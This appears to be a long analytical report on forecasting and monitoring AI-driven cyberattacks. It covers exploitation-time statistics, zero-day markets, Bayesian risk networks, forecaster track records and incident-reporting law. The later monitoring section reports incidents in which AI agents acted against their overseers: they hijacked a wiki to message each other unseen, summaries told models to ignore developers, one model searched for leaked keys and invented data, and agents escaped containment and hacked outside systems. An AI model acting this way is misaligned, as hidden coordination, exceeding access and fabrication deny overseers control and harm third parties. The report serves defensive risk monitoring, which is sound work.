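Google's Mandiant unit measures time to exploitation from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's average as 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates minus seven for 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures from the day a flaw's CVE entry appears to the earliest evidence of an attack. Rapid7 (2026) stops counting when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws. Tenable's *Why Early Visibility Matters* uses the company's own list.

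| Source | From | To | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | patch | first exploitation | mean −7 days (2025, estimate) | −1 (2024) |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry | earliest evidence | median 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | publication | CISA's list | median 5.0, mean 28.5 days (2025) | 8.5 and 61.0 (2024) |
| Tenable | disclosure | Tenable's list | median 5, mean 42 days (January 2024 to September 2025) | – |

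A few flaws exploited long before a patch exists can make the mean time to exploitation negative. If attackers exploit eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 60 days before it, the mean is minus eight days, but the median is plus five, and defenders had time to patch eight of the ten. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) treats Mandiant's minus seven as a median, which would mean that attackers usually strike before the patch, but the figure is a mean and doesn't establish that. The mean can also fall because investigators discover that an old zero-day had been in use for longer than they thought.

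Tenable's median of five days differs from VulnCheck's 80 largely because they counted different flaws. Tenable's October 2025 report covered only flaws published since January 2024. A flaw published in September 2025 could enter its data only if attackers had used it within a few weeks, so slow cases were missing. VulnCheck included every flaw with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 30% of those were more than a year old.

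The drop in VulnCheck's own median from 120 to 80 days doesn't show that attackers are working faster. They have many more new flaws to choose from, which lowers the median even if their speed hasn't increased. About 200 flaws went from publication to known exploitation within 31 days in the first half of 2026, close to VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The share that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

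These figures stop in June, before the PaperCut attacker broke in within four days of the vendor's warning. Comparing the number of flaws exploited within seven days of publication with the number in the same months a year earlier would show whether that speed is becoming normal. This count avoids negative averages, and old flaws can't distort it.

Defenders have also used the appearance of public exploit code as a sign that attacks are close. Tenable examined 63,862 flaws and found such code for 2.6% of them. In 56% of those cases, or about 1.5% of all the flaws examined, the code appeared in under seven days.

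That sign is becoming less useful. In Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the official warnings and patches for hundreds of browser and operating-system flaws. For more than 200 of them, it could at least crash the software reliably. The working exploits it built had a median cost of about $25, and 80% were for flaws with no public exploit. Anyday sells access to the results, and crashing software is far short of controlling a machine. Still, defenders can no longer assume that a flaw without public exploit code is safe to leave until next month.

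### More flaws, or more attacks?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. New CVEs rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's (2026) summary of its figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites a projection of 96,000 for the whole year.

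Most of this growth comes from people who want flaws fixed, since a CVE entry normally exists because somebody reported the flaw. AI has probably contributed a good deal, but nobody knows how much, because CVE entries have no standard label for flaws that AI found and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 CVEs to AI. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its project to secure widely used software, and VulnCheck could trace 126 of them to published CVEs.

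Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for new flaws in general. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 0.7% to 2.2%. Google found that half of the flaws it attributed to AI would let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It says this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical systems.

Exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure. VulnCheck recorded 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited flaws. It calls the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest".

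Google's later figures are less comforting. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or almost 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or fewer than 11 a month. The number it rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75. The two companies count very differently. VulnCheck found 495 exploited flaws in six months, a third of them in website software such as WordPress plugins, so its total could easily hide a rise in the most serious attacks.

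Zero-days are better evidence of what attackers find for themselves, because Google defines them as flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The monthly average rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. If that rate lasted all year, the total would be about 130, a record. Better detection can also raise the count, and Google revises old figures as it discovers past attacks.

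Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that already had patches. By its rounded averages, about four of the seven additional flaws exploited each month already had patches, and the other three were zero-days. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits.

If so, defenders' work is unintentionally causing some of the growth on the attackers' side. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust's customers needed the patch. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. Without Hacktron, the flaw might have stayed hidden for years, or a spy agency might have found it first. A monitoring body can't determine which would have happened, but it can report exploited zero-days and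 exploited patched flaws separately and leave the total CVE count out of its forecast.

Even with zero-days, investigators can rarely tell whether the attackers used AI. In the first case Google confirmed, in May 2026, the clues to AI use included an invented severity score and textbook formatting in the exploit's code, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An attacker could delete such clues in a few minutes.

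### What attackers sell

BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied adverts for zero-day exploits on criminal sites from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32% were for Microsoft products, 15% for WordPress and 7% for Fortinet. Many adverts described exploits with qualities that a broad automated campaign requires. In 44% the target was reachable from the internet, and in 34% the seller claimed that the attacker needed no password.

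Some deals closed in under six hours, so someone who checks the forums weekly would miss them. BI.ZONE also offers no independent confirmation that the exploits worked. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the advertised flaws never received a public description. Criminals may hold many real flaws that defenders don't know about, or many sellers may have been lying. For the remaining 23%, a researcher could measure the lead time between the advert and the public description.

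Criminals also sell access to networks they have broken into. Adverts for access to Russian companies rose by 20% in January to July 2026, a slower rise than before, according to CNews' *«Дыры» в ИТ-системах российских компаний все чаще выставляют на продажу* (2026). These sales should be a good leading indicator because they happen before the damage. In 2025, 30% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated began with a break-in by a different attacker, up from 15% the year before.

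However, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. Attackers who specialise in break-ins increasingly install their partner's tools during the first intrusion, so they don't need to advertise the access. Public adverts are now probably mostly for access that nobody ordered in advance. They could still reveal a campaign like PaperCut if the attacker decided to sell, since one seller would suddenly be offering access to dozens of organisations that all ran the same product.

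AI attack services are harder to track. An early example, WormGPT, was a chatbot without safeguards that its maker advertised on criminal forums in 2023. CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026) reports BI.ZONE's finding that attackers' interest in AI rose sharply from 2025, but interest is a poor guide to ability. What sellers promise is a better guide. A chatbot subscriber still has to carry out the attack, whereas a fee for each completed break-in would suggest that the seller's agents work reliably. The absence of such services wouldn't be very reassuring, because Cairn is free and criminals can run it on stolen model access.

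### SENTINEL and the limits of listening to Telegram

In *SENTINEL* (December 2025), Saeed and Huang present a system that uses Telegram conversations to detect cyberattacks early. They collected 365,471 messages from 16 public channels and took 6,957 attack events from Hackmageddon, a website that compiles public reports of cyber incidents. They used only messages and events from 2023 onwards.

SENTINEL works in four steps:

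1. A language model converts each message into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The system averages these for each channel and day.
2. It links each day to the next day and to the day a week later, so that the record for one day can draw on the days around it.
3. A classifier learns from 70% of the days which patterns go with a recorded attack.
4. The classifier then decides, for each of the remaining days, whether an attack took place.

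It was right on 91% of the test days. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89, compared with 0.84 when the system used only the text and ignored the links between days.

The test involves no lead time, although its description includes the word "early". SENTINEL uses a day's messages to detect whether an attack happened that same day, so people may have been discussing an attack already under way. Saeed and Huang also didn't reserve a later period for testing, so test days could fall between training days from the same week. Classifying those days is easier than predicting attacks in a future period the system has never seen.

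The accuracy is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many days had no attack. If the 6,957 events cover about 900 days, they averaged more than seven a day, and days without an attack would be very rare. Even if only a quarter of the events had a usable date and those fell at random, about 85% of days would have at least one, and a program that always answered "attack" would be right that often.

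The messages were also not mainly attackers' conversations. One channel, cybersecurityexperts, supplied 64% of them. Other channels are named after a professional security qualification, a bug bounty company and the investigative journalists at Bellingcat. Saeed and Huang warn that sensational news could mislead the system and that incident dates are often late or incomplete. A more useful test would be to train the system on data up to a fixed date, have it predict large attacks a week ahead over the following six months, and compare the result with the base rate.

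### What to record, and which readings would be warnings

The thresholds below are starting points that a monitoring body should fix in advance and then test. The zero-day threshold allows for chance. If the true rate stayed at 11 a month, only about one month in 100 would have 20 or more. Attackers sometimes use several zero-days together, so the body should look at the cases in such a month before changing a forecast.

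| Measure | Source and frequency | Typical delay | Reading that would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker prices for server and firewall exploits | Crowdfense's list; check monthly | unknown; lists can go years without a change | prices halve while more zero-days appear in attacks |
| Cost of finding or exploiting a flaw | a repeat of the Xint or Anyday test, monthly, with new flaws | days | an open-weight model gains control of a machine from most new server patches for under $100 |
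| Flaws exploited within seven days | VulnCheck's data, monthly | weeks | twice as many as in the same months a year earlier |
| Zero-days used in attacks | Google Threat Intelligence Group, yearly with occasional updates | a month or more, then revisions | 20 or more in a month |
| New CVEs | the public catalogue, daily | about 15 days to reach the US national database | none by itself |
| Adverts for zero-days | BI.ZONE's studies; the body's own weekly or daily collection | two to three weeks for the studies | unrelated sellers offer exploits for the same internet-facing product within a month |
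| Adverts for network access | same as for zero-days | under two weeks for the studies | one seller offers dozens of organisations that run the same product |
| AI attack services | the body's own collection, monthly | days | several sellers charge for each completed break-in |
| Telegram discussion | public channels, daily | hours | none until a system beats the base rate on future attacks |

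## Turning indicators into a probability

Forecasters usually turn indicators into a probability by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for each indicator. For a rare event, the choice of base rate can change the probability more than any single indicator does, and counting the same evidence twice can distort it even more.

### Choosing a base rate

A forecaster takes a base rate from a reference class, the past periods or cases treated as similar to the one ahead. By the end of November 2026, agents had clearly broken into at least 100 organisations in one campaign, PaperCut, and arguably in a second, the Cairn campaign against manufacturers and retailers. Nobody had reported an AI-run incident that caused $1 billion in losses or stopped an essential service for a day. Of the eight older attacks from 2016 to 2024, at least four were that severe: WannaCry, NotPetya, Colonial Pipeline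 and Change Healthcare.

| Event | Reference class | Events | Months | Chance per month | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI campaign | January 2025 to November 2026, PaperCut only | 1 | 23 | 4.3% | 41% |
| Broad AI campaign | same months, with Cairn | 2 | 23 | 8.7% | 66% |
| Broad AI campaign | April to November 2026, PaperCut only | 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 80% |
| Broad AI campaign | same months, with Cairn | 2 | 8 | 25% | 97% |
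| Severe AI incident | January 2025 to November 2026 | 0 | 23 | about 2% | 22% |
| Severe AI incident | severe attacks of any kind, 2016–2024, if agents ran a tenth of them | 4 | 108 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Severe AI incident | same attacks, if agents ran half of them | 4 | 108 | 1.9% | 20% |

The yearly estimates for a broad campaign run from 41% to 97%, although they all rest on the same one or two events. The higher estimates count from April 2026, when models' hacking scores jumped. That is reasonable, since 2027 will probably resemble late 2026 more than early 2025. But a forecaster who picks the start date after seeing the events can get almost any rate, so publishing the range is safer.

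The 23 months of data contain no severe incidents, but the rate may still be above zero. One standard correction adds half an event and one month, giving 0.5 events in 24 months, or about 2% a month. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one event and two months, giving 1 event in 25 months, or 4% a month. There is too little data to tell which estimate is closer. Even if the true rate were 10% a month, there would be about a 9% chance of 23 months without a severe incident.

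The last two rows start from the rate of attacks of every kind and multiply it by the share that agents might carry out. This is a useful check because agents may partly replace human attackers rather than add to them. The overall rate is probably too low, since the eight attacks aren't a complete list of large incidents, and the agents' share is a guess. A probability of 2% a month is a fair starting estimate for the first severe AI incident.

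### Losses that a few events dominate

A White House estimate put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. The average loss across a handful of large attacks will be very different depending on whether NotPetya is included. Ransom demands in ordinary crime are similarly skewed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which the mean demand to firms with $10 million to $50 million in revenue was $1.7 million, about five times the median. Different companies' figures for the mean ransom payment, across firms of all sizes and for different years, ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million.

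For this reason it is better to forecast the chance that losses pass a threshold than the average loss. If too few events have passed the threshold, a forecaster can estimate that chance from smaller ones. Large losses often roughly follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Suppose AI agents caused two $100 million incidents a year. A $1 billion incident would then come about every five years if the factor is 10, or every two years if it is 4. Nobody has enough AI-run cases to estimate the factor, so a monitoring body should show results for more than one value.

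### Adding a second sign

An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a 2% probability to about 7.5%. A second indicator with the same ratio, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 4 again. Together they raise the original odds of 2 to 98 to 32 to 98, a probability of about 25%. If the second indicator only repeats the first, as when two newspapers cover the same Google report, the probability stays at about 7.5%.

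Most pairs of signs fall between these extremes. The calculation should use the second sign's likelihood ratio in months when the first has already appeared. If, in those months, the second sign appears before 90% of incidents but also in 60% of months without an incident, its ratio is only 1.5, and the two signs together give a probability of about 11%.

AI indicators overlap because one stronger model can move nearly all of them. When a company releases such a model, scores on cyber ranges rise, time horizons lengthen and the cost of building an exploit falls. People also use the model to find more flaws, so the number of new CVEs goes up. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its success on Zero Energy were two measurements of the same model. Someone who treated five results like these as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise their probability from 2% to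 95%, even though all five might reflect a single new model.

A simple precaution is to sort the signs by cause (what models can do, who has access to them, who wants to attack, what is exposed) and count only the strongest sign in each group. The groups still overlap a little, since a free, capable model might draw in new attackers.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network makes these overlaps explicit. Each node is an uncertain quantity with a few possible states, such as whether attackers have a certain kind of agent. Arrows show which quantities affect others, and each node has a table of the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When the forecaster enters a new observation, software recalculates the probabilities of the other nodes.

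Here is a small network with invented numbers. The top node is whether attackers have agents capable of a severe attack, and the forecaster initially puts the probability that they do at 20%. If they do, the chance of a severe incident is 6% a month, and if they don't, it is 1%, which works out to 2% a month overall. Two test results also depend on the top node. Each comes out high 90% of the time if attackers have such agents and 10% of the time if they don't.

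| What the forecaster has seen | Attackers have capable agents | Severe incident this month |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 20% | 2.0% |
| one high test result | 69% | 4.5% |
| two high test results | 95% | 5.8% |
| two high results and an independent sign of an attack, with a ratio of 4 | 96% | 20% |

In this network, no number of test results can raise the probability above 6%, because the tests measure only whether the agents are capable. A forecaster who multiplied the likelihood ratios as if the test results were independent would reach 9.7% after two high results and 56% after five. The sign of an attack changes the forecast much more than the second test does, because it adds new information.

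Jackson and colleagues propose networks of this kind for AI cyber risk, with numbers drawn from incident records, model evaluations, research and expert opinion. An expert's estimate can be given the weight of a certain number of observed cases, so that real data gradually outweigh it. Their phishing example has nodes for an AI's command of language and for email filtering, and its final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The example illustrates the network's structure and does not estimate the actual risk.

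For worked numbers, Murray and colleagues are more useful. They built nine networks, one for each of nine types of attack, and estimated four things in each: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. One network covers a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm that has a vulnerable public website or application. Without useful help from AI, they put the chance of each step at:

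| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get in | 60% |
| Run the attacker's programs | 50% |
| Gain greater privileges | 70% |
| Map the network | 85% |
| Reach other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Take the data out | 85% |
| Lock the files | 80% |
| **All nine** | **6.4%** |

If agents raised the first two steps to 80% and 70% and changed nothing else, the total would almost double, to 11.9%.

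To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how each number would change if a model could solve particular hacking tasks. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. They covered only the ransomware scenario, and for the other eight the researchers had a language model play five different experts. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimate in the other two partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates had, which looks more like an artefact than a finding. In the ransomware scenario, where the two groups can be compared, the human experts sometimes expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

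The networks also treat every step as a success or failure and leave out how defenders might respond. They model one target at a time, which is a more serious weakness for forecasting a broad campaign. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 organisations, each with a 6.4% chance of being breached. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker breaches about 64 and almost never reaches 100. But the targets may all run the same software. If the attacker's exploit works in only 8% of campaigns, and then breaches 80% of the targets, each organisation's risk is still 6.4%, yet 8% of campaigns breach about 800 organisations. The PaperCut campaign exploited a flaw shared by many organisations, so a network for large incidents needs a node for such a flaw.

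Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a finished network by checking whether it would have predicted a known campaign from only the data available beforehand. A monitoring body could do this for PaperCut, as long as the network's builders hadn't adjusted it with PaperCut in mind.

### Panels, tournaments and markets

Someone has to supply numbers like the 6% and 1% in the small network. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the standard approach of treating expert judgment as a starting belief and updating it with limited data, such as a new model evaluation.

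The experts don't all need to be security specialists. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) recounts how Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran forecasting tournaments that identified the best human predictors, known as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one round that asked about financial losses from cybercrime and about a smaller AI harm event, with many questions tied to specific scenarios for AI progress.

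Tying a question to a scenario is useful because the answer directly fills in one arrow of a network. The institute did this for biology in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, which surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 expert forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving virology problems. In a cyber version, respondents could estimate the chance of a severe incident within a year of an open-weight model solving Zero Energy, and the chance if none does.

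Public probabilities for autonomous AI cyberattacks are scarce. In the forum thread *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that the institute had completed private research on AI and cybersecurity risk and would soon publish some of it. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) forecasts attackers' abilities up to 2028 but gives no probabilities. It expects more attackers to be able to run multi-step campaigns in 18 to 36 months. At least three groups were using Cairn for break-ins before the end of 2026.

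The NCSC's view that fully automated "advanced" attacks were unlikely by 2027 is the nearest thing to an official probability with a date. UK intelligence assessments use a standard scale on which "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, so the forecast was presumably around 30%.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can react within minutes and reward traders for being right. They can also reveal information that no panel has. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that on the prediction market Polymarket, large bets on unlikely war outcomes won 52% of the time, which suggests that some bettors had seen classified plans. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes such trading as rampant. In a market on AI incidents, an employee who knew that a laboratory's agents had escaped might move the price days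 before the company disclosed the escape.

That would be a real warning, but it would come from someone breaking confidence for money, and attackers could also profit by betting on a campaign and then carrying it out. If a contract on a 100-organisation campaign cost five cents and paid a dollar, a $10,000 bet would pay $200,000. By the earlier estimate, 100 break-ins with Kimi K3.1 Pro might cost about $42,000. A bet that size would push up the price in a small market and might erase the profit, but the risk is a good reason to keep the stakes low. A panel avoids this problem, and its members can also explain their reasons.

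### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one such problem in September 2026.

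Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, people predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is only one benchmark, but the forecast from AISI's time horizons also underestimated progress, by more than a year.

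Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, but they did about as well as experts overall in a 2022 tournament that also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 169 participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

The record suggests that cyber forecasts should use earlier dates for what models will be able to do. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. In the small network, earlier dates mean a higher chance that attackers already have capable agents.

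This correction is easy to overdo. Forecasters have been correcting themselves, so adding a large correction to their revised forecasts would correct for the same mistakes twice. Todd had fixed two of his own mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters shifted even more.

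### Capability has often arrived well before harm

The opposing case accepts that models are improving quickly but denies that large harm will soon follow. Todd found support for it too, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor restate their argument that AI's effects arrive slowly because people and institutions take time to adopt it. Cyberattacks showed a similar lag in 2026. Scores jumped in April, but officials reported no comparable rise in attacks until the autumn. Koch also cites OpenAI's finding that malicious users often add AI to their old methods and gain speed more than new abilities.

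Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled labour limited attacks, even though vulnerable targets were plentiful. In the UK, for instance, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. But most steps in an attack needed a trained person, and many people with those skills could earn a comfortable living legally. The threat of arrest deterred others. If this explains why harm lagged behind capability, the delay is less reassuring, because agents remove the need for more people. An attacker with hundreds of agents, like the one in the PaperCut case, is what we would expect if Murphy and Stone are right.

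Their argument is stronger for broad campaigns than for severe ones. More labour lets criminals attack more small organisations, but many criminals want money rather than to shut down electricity or hospitals for a day.

In the small network, this dispute concerns the arrow from capable agents to a severe incident, so better test scores can't settle it. Suppose a forecaster is sure that attackers now have capable agents, and gives equal weight to the view that the delay continues, with a 1% chance of a severe incident each month, and the view that it has ended, with a 6% chance. The probability of at least one severe incident in 2027 is then about 32%. If the forecaster gave the first view 90% of the weight, it would be about 15%. These inputs are judgments, but both results seem defensible, and even the lower one is not small.

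If 2027 passed without a severe incident, the forecaster who began with equal weights should lower the weight on the second view from 50% to 35%, which would reduce the monthly probability from 3.5% to 2.7%. A quiet year is therefore modest evidence that the delay is continuing, but not enough to justify abandoning the second view.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The Brier score is IARPA's probability score with the scale reversed. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The forecast of about 30% for fully automated "advanced" attacks by 2027 scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if PaperCut counts. If PaperCut wasn't "advanced" enough to count and nothing else qualifies, the forecast scores (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so whether the forecast beats that baseline depends on what "advanced" means.

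Scoring forecasts of a rare event takes a very long time, even when everyone agrees on the wording. If one forecaster says 2% every month, another says 4%, and the true rate is 4%, the second gets the better total score only if incidents occur in more than 3% of months. They would have to keep forecasting for about 87 years for that to be 95% likely.

Practice questions about nearer and more common events give an answer much sooner. If the true rate is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% will beat one who says 40% with about 95% probability after 65 independent questions. At five questions a month, that takes 13 months. Suitable questions for 2027 would include:

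- Will an open-weight model solve Zero Energy in at least one AISI run by 30 June?
- Will GreyNoise or Unit 42 report a campaign in the first quarter in which agents broke into at least 10 organisations?
- Will VulnCheck count more than 220 flaws in the first half of the year that went from publication to known exploitation within 31 days?
- Will Google Threat Intelligence Group's first full count of zero-days for the year exceed 130?

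One new model could settle several such questions at once, in which case 65 questions would provide less evidence than 65 independent ones. Forecasters who do well on questions near 50% also may not be able to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. The practice set should include many questions about actual attacks, because someone who predicts models' test scores well could still be wrong about how soon attackers will use those models.

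## Who watches, what must be reported and when to raise the alarm

A forecast can only use signs that somebody notices and passes on. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and sent each other about 18,000 posts there over two months. Outside researchers found the posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, noticed them. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks by then, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

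### What each body can see

| Body | What it publishes | How fast | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | accounts of incidents, model test results | days to many months | other companies' agents; open-weight models that attackers run; whatever their own monitors miss |
| Evaluators working inside them | reports on one company's models and safeguards | weeks to months | anything outside the agreed scope |
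| UK and US AI institutes | capability scores | usually within weeks of a release | most training runs; real attacks |
| National cyber agencies | alerts, advisories, lists of exploited flaws | hours to weeks | events inside laboratories; victims who stay silent |
| OECD incident monitor | entries based on news stories | soon after press coverage | anything the press has missed |
| Insurers | claims statistics, estimates of losses | months, often yearly | uninsured losses; break-ins that lead to no claim |
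| Internet sensor operators | scanning and attack traffic | the same day for customers, weeks for full analyses | the attacker's instructions; attacks aimed at a few chosen targets |

AI companies see many of the earliest signs and mostly decide for themselves when to publish them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In one, 27 summaries that an unreleased model wrote of its own work contained instructions to ignore developers' messages. In another, a model searched public code for leaked keys, then invented earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. The earliest case dated from October 2025, 11 months before the disclosure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, so it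 may have discovered the oldest cases late.

OpenAI also announced a voluntary procedure for disclosing future cases, which any employee can flag. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer and have no fixed deadline. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would therefore fall into this last category.

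The AI institutes measure what a model can do, often just before or after its release. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A week is enough to run a set of hacking tests, but not to learn much about what the company's agents did during months of training.

The OECD's monitor covers the most countries and is the easiest to misread. Its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* first states that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other companies and caused cybersecurity breaches. It then classifies the event as a "hazard", meaning harm might happen, on the grounds that the news article described no actual harm. Software wrote both the statement and the classification. Anyone who counts only entries labelled "incident"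 would miss this one.

Insurers learn about losses, which the other bodies mostly don't measure. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that the insurance industry set up, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. It published the estimate about seven weeks after the company shut down its systems, which is too late for a warning but soon enough to settle whether an incident passed the $1 billion threshold. Insurers can also help earlier, because some scan their customers' systems and can require repairs as a condition of cover.

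### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, so they can examine models during training as well as the monitors and staff procedures around them.

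Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face, among others.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, on narrower terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't keep that promise. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study models'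 internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, under an arrangement described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. The paper treats this right to explain Apollo's working conditions as essential. The right is also useful to a monitoring body, since a refusal would at least show where to ask more questions.

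These arrangements should produce much better assessments than a week with a finished model, but they may not produce faster warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and came out in May. The first stray file in OpenAI's package store dates from 20 April, after the assessment period but before the report was published. An evaluator who sees agents getting online needs permission to tell the company's security staff within the hour, and a named government contact if the staff don't act. A monitoring body should ask whether each agreement includes both.

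### What the law requires

Four laws matter most here. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply to AI developers. CIRCIA, a US federal law, applies to victims that run critical infrastructure, such as pipelines or hospitals.

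| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | "critical safety incidents", mostly ones with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | in force since January 2026 |
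| New York RAISE Act | largely the same as in California | 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US CIRCIA | substantial cyber incidents at critical infrastructure operators | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | binding only once a final rule takes effect |

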